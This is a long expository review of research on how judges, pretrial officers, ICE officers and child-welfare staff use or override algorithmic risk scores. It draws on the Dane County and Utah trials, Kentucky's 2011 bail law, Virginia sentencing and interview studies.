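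In *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, the same researchers (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) report on their work in Polk and Linn Counties in Iowa, and say that Polk County began a testing period in January 2018. In 2024 the team was still checking whether its two explanations for Dane County also held elsewhere.

### More release in Utah, but no extra bail

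The Utah trial has 9,855 first-arrest cases, about five times as many as the published Dane County analysis. Judges decided on paper, without a hearing. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. They left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues report each combination of advice and decision as a share of all cases in the group. Without the PSA, the DMF recommended ROR for 13.3% of defendants who then received it and 52.7% who received cash bail instead, a total of 66.0%. Judges therefore granted ROR in 20% of the cases where the DMF recommended it (13.3/66.0). With the PSA, they did so in 28% (18.0/64.1). Where the DMF recommended something other than ROR, judges still granted ROR in 15% of cases without the PSA (5.0/34.0) and 16% with it (5.6/35.9).

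| Place | Recommendation | ROR without PSA | ROR with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | ROR | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | ROR | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Other than ROR | 15% | 16% |

In Utah, agreement between judge and recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. But the Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, so most of the recommendations they had been rejecting were lenient. They began to follow some of these, which raised the share of all defendants granted ROR from 18% to 24%.

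Green and Chen's bail task produced more release at low perceived risk and more detention at high perceived risk, but only the first effect appeared in Utah. Among defendants whom the DMF did not recommend for ROR, the ROR rate rose by about one percentage point, with a margin of error of a little over two points. This rules out a fall as large as the one in Dane County, from 57% to 48%.

The Utah judges may have had little room to become harsher, since they already denied ROR to 85% of these defendants, but that is probably not the whole reason. In Dane County, the PSA multiplied the odds of cash bail by 1.4 where the DMF advised it. The same change in Utah would have lowered the ROR rate from 15% to about 11%, a drop the trial was large enough to detect. The Dane County estimate is uncertain, though, and the true multiplier could be close to 1.

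The comparison also treats every decision except ROR as the same, so the table would not show if a judge became harsher by raising bail from $500 to $5,000 after seeing a high score. Dane County's judges set larger amounts at the highest scores, so this could have happened in Utah too.

### Whether Utah's decisions improved

Imai and colleagues judged the quality of decisions under a range of assumptions about the harm of imposing cash bail, the harm of a new arrest after cash bail, and the regret a judge should feel if the bail turned out to be needless. No result held for every combination. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions with the PSA were better than those without it. Assuming a small amount of regret also favoured the PSA, but this effect weakened as the assumed regret increased.

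Their figures on new arrests within two years also allow the simpler count from Dane County. For every 1,000 defendants, judges without the PSA granted ROR to 183, about 22 with a new arrest and 161 without. Judges with the PSA granted ROR to 236, about 30 with a new arrest and 206 without. The PSA therefore led to about 45 fewer needless cash bails and 8 more releases followed by a new arrest. On these figures, the PSA group did better if a needless cash bail counts at least a fifth as much as a release followed by a new arrest.

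For someone who thinks Utah sets too much cash bail, this result is a success for the tool, but it need not mean that the judges became better at recognising who was safe to release. If they had become equally lenient for any other reason, such as an instruction from the state's chief justice, the count of wrong decisions might have fallen by a similar amount. Of the 53 extra people released, about 8 (16%) had a new arrest, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%. Among defendants given cash bail without the PSA, the figure was 17%, even though some of them must have spent part of the time in jail.

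### Several routes to the same decision

Judges in Utah may have released more people because they estimated the risk to be lower or because a lenient recommendation protected them from blame. A change in estimated risk or concern about blame could equally explain the harsher treatment of high scorers in Dane County.

The resemblance between the Dane County and laboratory results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Green and Chen compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, whereas the trials compare decisions under the same recommendation. For defendants with the same recommendation, the risk a judge perceives could be very different with and without the score.

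Besides the score, the printout listed the past events behind each input, which a busy judge might otherwise have missed. In Utah, a judge without the PSA had to look up the person's record separately. Judges may have released some defendants because the printout made it obvious that they had no record, and a plain list of convictions could have had the same effect.

A trial could separate these influences by randomly giving judges one of three printouts: the criminal history alone, the history with scores, or the history with scores and the recommendation. If judges changed their decisions only when they saw the recommendation, protection from blame would explain the change better than new information would. Researchers could also ask judges to estimate risk after a random sample of decisions. This might make judges think more about risk in later cases, so it would be best to ask near the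 end of the trial.

### When one judge decides both kinds of case

In the court trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, perhaps often on the same day, whereas each participant in Green and Chen's experiment either always saw scores or never saw them. The analyses of the trials assume that a score shown in one case does not affect a judge's decision in another. If there is such spillover, the comparison group no longer shows how judges decide without a risk assessment.

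The trial design would miss the kind of lasting change in reasoning that worries Green and Chen. Suppose a judge used to set cash bail for 25% of defendants, but after months of reading printouts about new arrests and missed court dates, he becomes more cautious with everyone and sets it for 30%. The rate would be 30% both with and without the PSA, so the trial would show no effect. A judge might also learn that a pending charge raises the score a lot and start treating pending charges more seriously even when no printout is available.

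In both places, the researchers analysed only first arrests. This keeps a judge's memory of a defendant's earlier score from affecting the results, but it doesn't remove the effect of what the judge has learned from other people's scores.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues looked for spillover in Dane County and reported evidence supporting their assumption that there was none. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the test could not have found the most likely kind. The test reorders which cases had a score to see whether the order matters, which can detect a judge who reacts to the score in the previous case. But every reordering leaves half of the cases with a score, so a judge who forms a new habit after seeing many scores would look the same in every order.

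Raji and Liu describe three ways in which a trial's design could itself affect how readily a judge follows advice. A judge might follow it more after seeing it more often. He might follow it less if it classes too many people as high risk for the court to handle, or if he sees it make mistakes. In a simple version of the first idea, the chance that a judge follows advice he would otherwise have gone against is

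*b* + *a* × share of past cases in which he saw a score.

Let *b* be 0.2 and *a* be 0.4. When the judge sees the score in half of the cases, as in a trial, he follows such advice 40% of the time. When he sees it in every case, he follows it 60% of the time. If following every recommendation would raise cash bail by 10 percentage points, the rise would be 4 points in the trial but 6 under full adoption. Under the second idea, the trial overstates the eventual effect because more exposure makes the judge less responsive.

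They tried these models on the Dane County data by simulating the decisions of additional, invented judges. In one comparison, two judges either each saw scores in half of their cases, or one saw them in every case and the other in none. Changing the assignment changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure deserves little weight, because the data included only 154 non-white women and even a small change can multiply a small estimate several times. The simulations also assume that judges behave as the models describe, so they show how far off the result could be but provide no evidence that the real judges behaved this way.

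The models mostly leave out the most important problem for judges' reasoning, which is that a judge might infer patterns from the scores and apply them to cases without one. Raji and Liu mention this possibility, but in their equations a judge without a score always makes his usual decision. The spillover in the example above, where cash bail rises to 30% in both groups, would therefore add to the errors that Raji and Liu simulate.

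### What it would take to detect a change in judges

Even without spillover, the published Dane County data could miss effects that matter. Cash bail differed between the two groups by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. To have a good chance of detecting an overall change, the trial needed a true effect of five to six points, and Green and Chen's bail score lowered detention by only 2.4. Effects on violent arrests are even harder to detect because these arrests are rare. In the published data, 49 defendants without the PSA and 60 with it had a violent arrest. That difference could be chance, but the data also can't rule out an increase of more than half. The full trial had more cases and found clear shifts in decisions, and Utah's data are better still for detecting effects.

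Researchers cannot remove spillover by adding more cases. They would have to randomise whole courts or judges, so that some always see scores and others never do. Dane County was too small for this. Raji and Liu say that only one judge took part, although the final summary refers to commissioners in the plural.

A trial that randomly assigns judges to receive scores needs many judges, because they differ so much. If 20 judges took part, half of them with scores, and their usual rates of cash bail had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 9 points, however many cases each judge heard. Measuring every judge's rate before the trial would reduce the margin, because judges could then be compared partly with their own earlier rates.

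Earlier records could also help with the trials that have already taken place. If judges in Dane County changed how they treated all defendants, their decisions without the PSA in 2018 should differ from their decisions in similar cases before mid-2017, when none of them had seen it. That comparison would not be randomised, so a new prosecutor or a rise in crime could produce the same difference.

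## Court records before and after scores were introduced

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants without money bail. Because the state did not change how it calculated risk scores, researchers can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. The Kentucky records are the best evidence from real courts that advice can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of risk. Records from other courts and agencies show how often officials override advice, and sometimes how well, but rarely whether they disagreed with the estimate or gave other factors more weight.

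### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. From March 2011 to July 2013, it used a checklist worth up to 24 points. Some questions covered the person's criminal record, such as missed court dates and pending cases. Others covered the current charge and whether the person had means of support and a verified local address. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

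Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence. The judge then decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not tell the judge the number of points.

The legislature passed House Bill 463 after the number of people behind bars had grown rapidly for a decade, and the law took effect on 8 June 2011. According to Albright, officers now had to report the risk level during the phone call, and the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give a reason, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

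The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. It could have used either cutoff with the same checklist, so its choice of 14 reflected how much risk it considered acceptable.

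Judges' decisions moved only part of the way towards the tool's recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the overall release rate, with or without money bail, rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool. The overall rate rose less than the rate of release without money bail because some of the defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

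Stevenson's study was the first of the law, and her comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed with it. The bill, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which probably left judges with a more serious mix of cases. It is also hard to tell why the effect faded. Judges may have returned to old habits, perhaps after someone they released was arrested again, but Kentucky also replaced the checklist in July 2013, so the later decisions involved a different score.

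### Adding a recommendation to a score that judges already had

Albright set out to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the checklist did not change. She left out offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, and reconstructed each defendant's points from the court data.

Her first comparison is a difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that the recommendation covered and subtracts the change in a group that it did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants, which hardly changed. If judges had become more lenient with everyone that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. The increase was between 10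 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

The second comparison looks at people near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is nearly as risky as someone with 14, but the judge hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second. After June 2011, the judge also received a recommendation to release the person with 13 points without money bail. Albright estimated how much more often judges released people without money bail just below the cut-off than just above it.

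That gap was 12.7 percentage points after the law, but the recommendation can't account for all of it. The label also changes at the cut-off, and people just above it are more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60% compared with 40%) because of how the checklist awards points. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

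| Cut-off | Changes at the cut-off after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The comparison is complicated because officers did not have to mention the risk level before the law, so some judges may have heard both the label and the recommendation for the first time in June 2011. Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had already heard the label. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cut-off, so the gap there should depend on the label. If the gap grew only because more judges were hearing the label, they must already have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

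In the other 20% of cases, the label was new and could account for part of the 6.2 points. Suppose the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the label and none of it from felony convictions. Since judges heard the label in only 80% of cases then, its full effect would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. The cases where it was new would contribute 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 for the recommendation. Albright therefore puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Among people with a score of 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

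The range understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for doubt about the label. The records include less than three months before the law, so the gaps measured for that period are imprecise, and the 80% figure depends on one of them. If judges had heard the label in only about half of cases, the same calculation would lower the bottom of the range to zero. In a March 2024 draft of the paper, Albright put the effect for these borderline cases at 50%. The paper was still under revision for an economics journal in December 2025, according to Albright's list of her work.

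A simpler test avoids the problem of the label. About 7% of the cases involved people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so a judge would have known they were low risk without being told. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The recommendation seems to have eliminated more than two-fifths of the harsh decisions in this group.

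Albright's conclusion still depends on the assumption that nothing else in June 2011 affected low- and high-risk defendants differently. If another part of the law led judges to take minor offences less seriously, the records would look much the same. This is less of a problem for the comparison at the cut-off because the people on either side are so similar. The two tests together are therefore more convincing than either alone.

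### Blame, obedience and effort

Albright's model predicts that if recommendations protect judges from blame, judges will become more lenient towards people whose risk level they already know, and they did. But other motives could have had the same effect. A judge may have thought that the legislature had settled how much risk was acceptable and felt bound by that. Another may have followed the recommendation because it was easier than giving a reason, even a two-word one. Neither motive requires fear of blame or a new estimate of the defendant's risk. The evidence that judges weighed their options differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did so because they were protected from blame.

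Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation. They cannot tell from the label "moderate risk" whether 10% or 40% of such defendants go on to miss court or be arrested. A judge who had assumed 40% might have inferred from the recommendation that the true figure was lower. This could explain part of the effect at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. It is a poor explanation for the effect on defendants with no points, unless judges had greatly overestimated the danger from someone with no record and a minor charge.

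Albright has become more cautious about the motive over time. The abstract of the March 2024 draft included the phrase "reputational cover" for judges. In a more recent abstract, Albright writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions" and that algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions". Researchers could test whether judges are trying to avoid blame by checking whether the recommendation had more effect on judges who were about to face voters. Angelova and colleagues found that kind of pattern before elections, but for recommendations to detain.

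The Kentucky result supports only part of Green and Chen's argument. It shows that advice can affect the second step of a decision in a real court. But they expected a score to make people more cautious by drawing attention to risk, whereas in Kentucky a recommendation made decisions more lenient. Most judges had apparently been told the risk level before the law took effect, so the records can't show how the level itself had affected their reasoning. The legislature had also voted for the change, whereas Green and Chen were most concerned about changes made without such a vote.

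### Overrides for Black and white defendants

Judges applied the new leniency unevenly. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), an earlier study of the same law, examined how judges used the scores of Black and white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons the racial gap grew. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

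The difference between counties could widen the racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose that judges in two counties release 30% of eligible defendants without money bail. One county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate to 60% after the law. The other has 50 of each, and its judges raise the rate to 35%. Across the two counties, the share released without money bail rises from 30% for both groups to about 51% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants.

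The overrides by individual judges are more troubling, but they have several possible explanations. The moderate-risk label covered 6 to 13 points, so Black defendants with that label might have had more points on average than white defendants with it. That probably explains little, because Albright's later analysis found that judges were about equally lenient with people who had 6 points and people who had 13. Judges may instead have relied on facts outside the checklist, such as details of the alleged offence. They may have thought a Black defendant riskier than a white one with the same facts, or accepted less risk from Black defendants. Only the last would be a difference in how judges weighed a given risk, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the others using court records.

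A statewide recommendation can help one group more than another even if the score is equally accurate for both. Testing only the score for bias would not reveal this difference.

### Risk labels in Florida and sentences in Virginia

In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), the economist Bo Cowgill had already studied Florida courts using the sudden change in risk label at a cut-off score. According to Albright's summary, a change of label affected what happened in the criminal case, so two people with almost the same underlying score could be treated differently because one fell just inside a higher category.

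Better information, even if crude, could explain such a result. An official who hears only "low" or "moderate" has good reason to think the person labelled moderate is riskier, and cannot know that the two people are one point apart. The 7.9-point gap between low and moderate risk in Kentucky before the law can be explained the same way. A label might also make an official more afraid of blame, since a newspaper could later report that the court had released someone classed as high risk. The cut-off shows that the label mattered, but only a change in advice about a known risk level, as in Kentucky, reveals much about why.

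Errors in sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence but do not predict anything, provide similar evidence. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which found that judges gave different sentences when the recommended sentence had been miscalculated, even though the facts of the crime were the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the Maryland judges in the study were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences and tended to discount mistakenly high ones. A judge who does not notice the mistake might take the recommendation as a sign of how serious the crime is, so this evidence doesn't rule out that recommendations affect sentences by giving judges information.

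Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that after the state adopted the tool, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that the tool had little or no effect on the overall rate of incarceration. As in Dane County, increases for some people and decreases for others left the average nearly the same.

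Longer sentences for high scorers could mean that judges raised their estimates of risk or that they cared more about risk than before. The treatment of young defendants is easier to interpret. Judges systematically gave them lighter sentences even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason to blame someone less. A judge could trust a score showing that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved a shorter sentence.

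A researcher who assumes that judges care only about reoffending will count each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as evidence that judges predict badly, even though the judge may have had another aim of sentencing in mind. Blame should play no part in bail decisions, but a bail judge may still think that jail does more harm to a teenager than to an adult, while the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds points for youth.

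Judges in Virginia also differed greatly in how closely they followed the tool, so an average effect describes few of them well. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan likewise found that judges' use of the tool in sentencing varied widely, although reformers have held the state up as a national model. Two people with the same score could therefore benefit from it quite differently depending on which judge heard the case.

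### Which judges override well

Overriding the tool improves a decision when the judge knows something relevant that the tool does not, and worsens it when the judge reacts to something irrelevant or gives a known fact too much weight. Angelova and colleagues tried to find out which was more common among 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

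That legal rule makes overrides easier to assess than in Virginia, because a judge is not supposed to depart from the tool to pursue another aim. But judges can still differ in how much risk they will accept, and a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct for that reason alone. To compare them fairly with the algorithm, researchers have to estimate whether it would have led to less misconduct while releasing the same number of people. They also have to deal with the selective labels problem.

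In Angelova and colleagues' analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than choosing at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The more successful judges seem to have made better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. In one example Albright cites from the same research, judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though such an arrest has almost no bearing on the next person to appear in court.

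A judge might react this way because the news makes violence seem more likely, which would be an error in estimating risk. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain the reaction, because public scrutiny of lenient judges may increase after a violent crime. In that case the judge's estimate could be sound, and only the level of risk the judge accepts would have changed. Training in statistics might help correct errors in estimating risk but would do little about fear of blame.

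The finding weakens the view that a judge's freedom to override will correct a tool's mistakes. But it does not show that courts should forbid overrides, because a ban would also block overrides by the judges who improve on the tool, and the law may require a judge to consider facts that no tool records. A court could instead try to learn what the better judges do. But there are only about six of them, so some may have done better by luck, and a pattern in what they pay attention to may not hold for other judges.

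### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Overrides look better at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. From August 2016, the staff who decided which reports to investigate saw a score from 1 to 20. Each child named in a report had one score for the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home and another for the chance of a further report, and the screen showed the highest of these scores. If any child scored at least 18 for removal from home, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

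The technical fault sometimes made database searches return zero instead of the actual count, so a family with a long history in the records could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Some of the differences came from ordinary changes in the records rather than the fault, such as when staff later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were on the wrong side of the threshold for mandatory investigation.

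Staff decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff were not ignoring it. That makes it encouraging evidence against strong automation bias that they were more willing to depart from scores that were wrong.

The staff may not have realised that anything was wrong with the tool. Suppose a caller describes serious violence and the worker can see earlier reports about the family, but the score is only 5. A worker who considers all of this will rate the risk above 5. Since the correct score would also have been higher, the decision will look as if the worker had corrected the fault. People who weigh a score against other evidence can limit the damage from errors without detecting them.

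The result therefore mainly concerns the first step, estimating risk. It also depends on the staff having other evidence, including the administrative records and the call. A bail judge who gets the criminal history from the same printout as the score would be in a weaker position, because a failed database search could leave a conviction out of both.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at differences by race and income in how often staff followed the tool. They found that introducing the tool did not significantly change existing disparities. The contrast with Kentucky is a reason not to assume that advice always has the same effect on disparities, though the two tools were used for very different decisions.

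### Comparing override rates

Override rates vary too much between places for a single figure to describe how officials treat advice. The table gives the rates for lenient and strict advice separately. The Kentucky figure combines the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail before the law (31%) with the estimated increase of 15 percentage points. The figures for Dane County and Utah come from the half of each trial in which judges saw the PSA.

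| Setting | Lenient advice overridden | Strict advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, 2011–2013 | About 54% | No strict advice |
| Utah bail | 72% | 16% |
| Dane County bail | 11% | 48% |
| Virginia sentencing | 57% | 27% |

In Virginia, lenient advice meant diversion to a punishment other than jail or prison. Hausman (2025) quotes the rates from Stevenson and Doleac in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

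Much of the variation depends on where a tool's designers set the cutoff. If Kentucky had recommended release only for people with fewer than 4 points, its judges would have overridden far fewer recommendations, even if they had made the same decisions. A low override rate may therefore mean that a tool's recommendations match what judges already do. Different cutoffs also help explain why judges mainly overrode lenient advice in Utah and strict advice in Dane County.

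An override rate also combines disagreement about how risky a defendant is with disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Counting overrides by risk level would help a little to separate the two, since a judge who accepts the estimates but tolerates less risk should mostly override recommendations for defendants near the cutoff.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identify frequent overrides as a main reason research has found only modest effects on judges' decisions. They drew on earlier systematic reviews, including one by Lawson and colleagues (2024), but found other studies through targeted searches and citations, and they acknowledge that their selection may be unrepresentative. They did not pool the results into an overall estimate. They also note that there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse, which a court would most want to know before discouraging them.

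Whether the effects seem modest also depends on what researchers measure. In Kentucky, judges' orders changed substantially, with release without money bail rising by about half among low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the release rate rose by only four percentage points. The change in orders is more relevant to how judges reason than the change in releases, which matters more for the jail population.

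### Changing policy through the software

The clearest case of a tool changing policy comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains people who may face deportation. Its officers consider many of the same things as bail judges, including whether a person might flee or be dangerous, but they are not independent, because their supervisors can overrule them.

ICE's risk-assessment software could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. On 5 June 2017 the agency removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After that, the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

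Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date. If the mix of people officers assessed did not suddenly change in early June, as this comparison assumes, an abrupt shift in decisions probably came from the software. The chance of release, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Before the tool stopped recommending release, officers overrode well over half of its release recommendations but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. A release recommendation seems to have worked as permission that an officer could use or ignore. After the change, officers released slightly more people against the tool's advice, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

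If officers had formed their own view of each person and used the tool only as a check, they should have overridden it much more often once it began to recommend detention for nearly everyone. They may instead have relied on the tool to estimate risk. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman can't separate the two effects, so officers may have believed that similar people had become riskier. They may also have seen the new recommendations as instructions from their managers. Hausman thinks the hierarchy may have given the recommendations extra weight, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to judges.

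Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. Kentucky also used recommendations to change how often officials released people, but it did so through a law that voters and defence lawyers could read and dispute. ICE officers made the final decisions throughout. Someone who monitored only how often they overrode advice to detain would have seen little change, even as the chance of release fell by half.

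## Interviews, observation and transcripts

Court records rarely show why a judge followed or rejected a score. To find out, researchers have interviewed judges, watched hearings and, in one child-welfare office, recorded officials as they discussed each case. Most of the officials in these studies used scores selectively or ignored them. Scores could still have too much influence, though, because a judge can ignore most scores and be swayed by a few, or doubt a score's accuracy and still use it as protection from criticism.

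### Scores as information

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Many of these judges valued scores because they had little other information. One received the reports only as each case was called. Another said that when he had time, he tried to work out what had produced a high score and whether he agreed with it. When he was in a hurry, he went straight to the score and used it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention.

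A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and saw little use in middling ones. Her view makes sense when she already thinks the defendant is an average risk. If she instead puts his risk at 60%, and a middling score corresponds to 25%, the score conflicts sharply with her estimate, and by ignoring it she may miss her own mistake.

A judge who uses a score in this way changes the estimate of risk but not necessarily how much weight risk gets. These two changes can be hard to tell apart, even in a judge's own account. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man with a long record, and therefore a high score, who was charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. She rejected the strict conditions that pretrial staff recommended. She may have thought a new arrest was unlikely, or that another arrest for a little crack would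 do too little harm to justify those conditions.

Months later, Esthappan watched Judge Garcia detain a low-scoring defendant charged with an offence involving a high-capacity magazine. Garcia interrupted the defendant's lawyer and said that the charge outweighed the score. She seems to have been thinking about how bad the harm could be, which the score did not measure. In both cases she relied on her own view of the charge, so neither is evidence that the score had changed how she weighed risk.

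### Justification and protection from blame

Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. If a victim wanted someone locked up, Hall could reply that the law and the score guided his choice of bail.

If Judge Hall had already decided on release, the score only gave him an explanation and did not change how much weight he gave to risk. But if he would otherwise have given in to the victim, the score made release easier for him and raised the level of risk he would accept. In that case, it changed how he weighed risk, even if his estimate of the risk stayed the same. The interview does not show which happened, and Judge Hall may not know.

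Judges in two of the four counties stood for re-election, which gave them good reason to want this protection. In one of those counties, judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, that they should avoid appearing in it the next day. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges usually began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they often said they were doing so "despite" the score and added a brief moral judgment about the case.

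Esthappan concludes that judges selectively used scores to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews are stronger evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so to justify punitive decisions. Judge Hall used scores to defend leniency, another judge advised following the tool when releasing someone on recognizance, and Judge Garcia detained the defendant in the magazine case despite his low score. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how judges' use of scores affected release.

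A 2019 national survey, cited by Esthappan, also suggests that judges may follow advice they doubt. While 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges' decisions therefore matched the recommendations more often than the judges agreed with the scores. These judges may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons, or followed the recommendations to protect themselves. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, a later study by the same research team (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues), draws on interviews with judges who used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to Esthappan's summary, those judges valued the scores but worried about their accuracy, and used them differently from case to case.

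### Decisions made before the judge sees the score

Fear of blame also affects the staff who prepare scores. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, mostly pretrial staff, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, where officers can override the tool's recommendation before it reaches the judge, one officer said he would always recommend against bail in rape cases. If the judge then released the defendant, nobody could blame the pretrial agency.

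Albright's model assumes that a lenient recommendation protects the official who follows it. It did not protect these officers, because prosecutors blamed them personally for what the tool recommended. One agency responded by stating on every report that the software had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. A recommendation seems to protect an official only if other people accept that the official did not make it.

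Officers also had some control over the score. Virginia's tool includes whether a defendant has a job, and two officers in the same agency gave different minimums for counting someone as employed, 20 hours a week and 30. Another officer said that when a defendant was close to the cut-off, he sometimes changed the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation would change. If it did, and he thought the new answer was legitimate, he kept it.

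An officer could make such an adjustment to correct a mistake or to get the result he wants. A judge who sees only the final score may take it for a neutral estimate when someone has already weighed the defendant's liberty against the risk. If the judge follows the score, the court's records will show the decision as agreement with the tool.

### Scores that judges ignore

Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, note that few studies have examined why judges may not regularly follow pretrial scores. One explanation is that judges see the scores as a threat. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, observed a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, people feared that predictive tools would make their skills less important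 and help managers monitor them. Some responded by delaying using a tool or manipulating its data, and judges in the court largely ignored the scores.

Angèle Christin had described similar tactics in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), which compares courts with newsrooms. People in both used algorithms less than their managers claimed. According to Stanford News (2017), her research covered three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, and included interviews with judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

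*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania used a sentencing tool even less, but for more ordinary reasons. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, and also probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did.

The tool gave the judges little they could use. It calculated a risk score, but after years of public criticism the commission had decided not to show the score to judges. Instead, the form read "Additional Information" if a defendant was at low or high risk and "NA" if the risk was in between. The first label was a recommendation to order a background report, but the judges already had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Several did not know where on the form to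 look. One judge, who did not believe the county had such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Pruss argues that these problems explain the disregard better than distrust of algorithms does. A slight majority of the judges supported using risk assessments somewhere in the criminal process, and many wanted more data. But some objected on principle. About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

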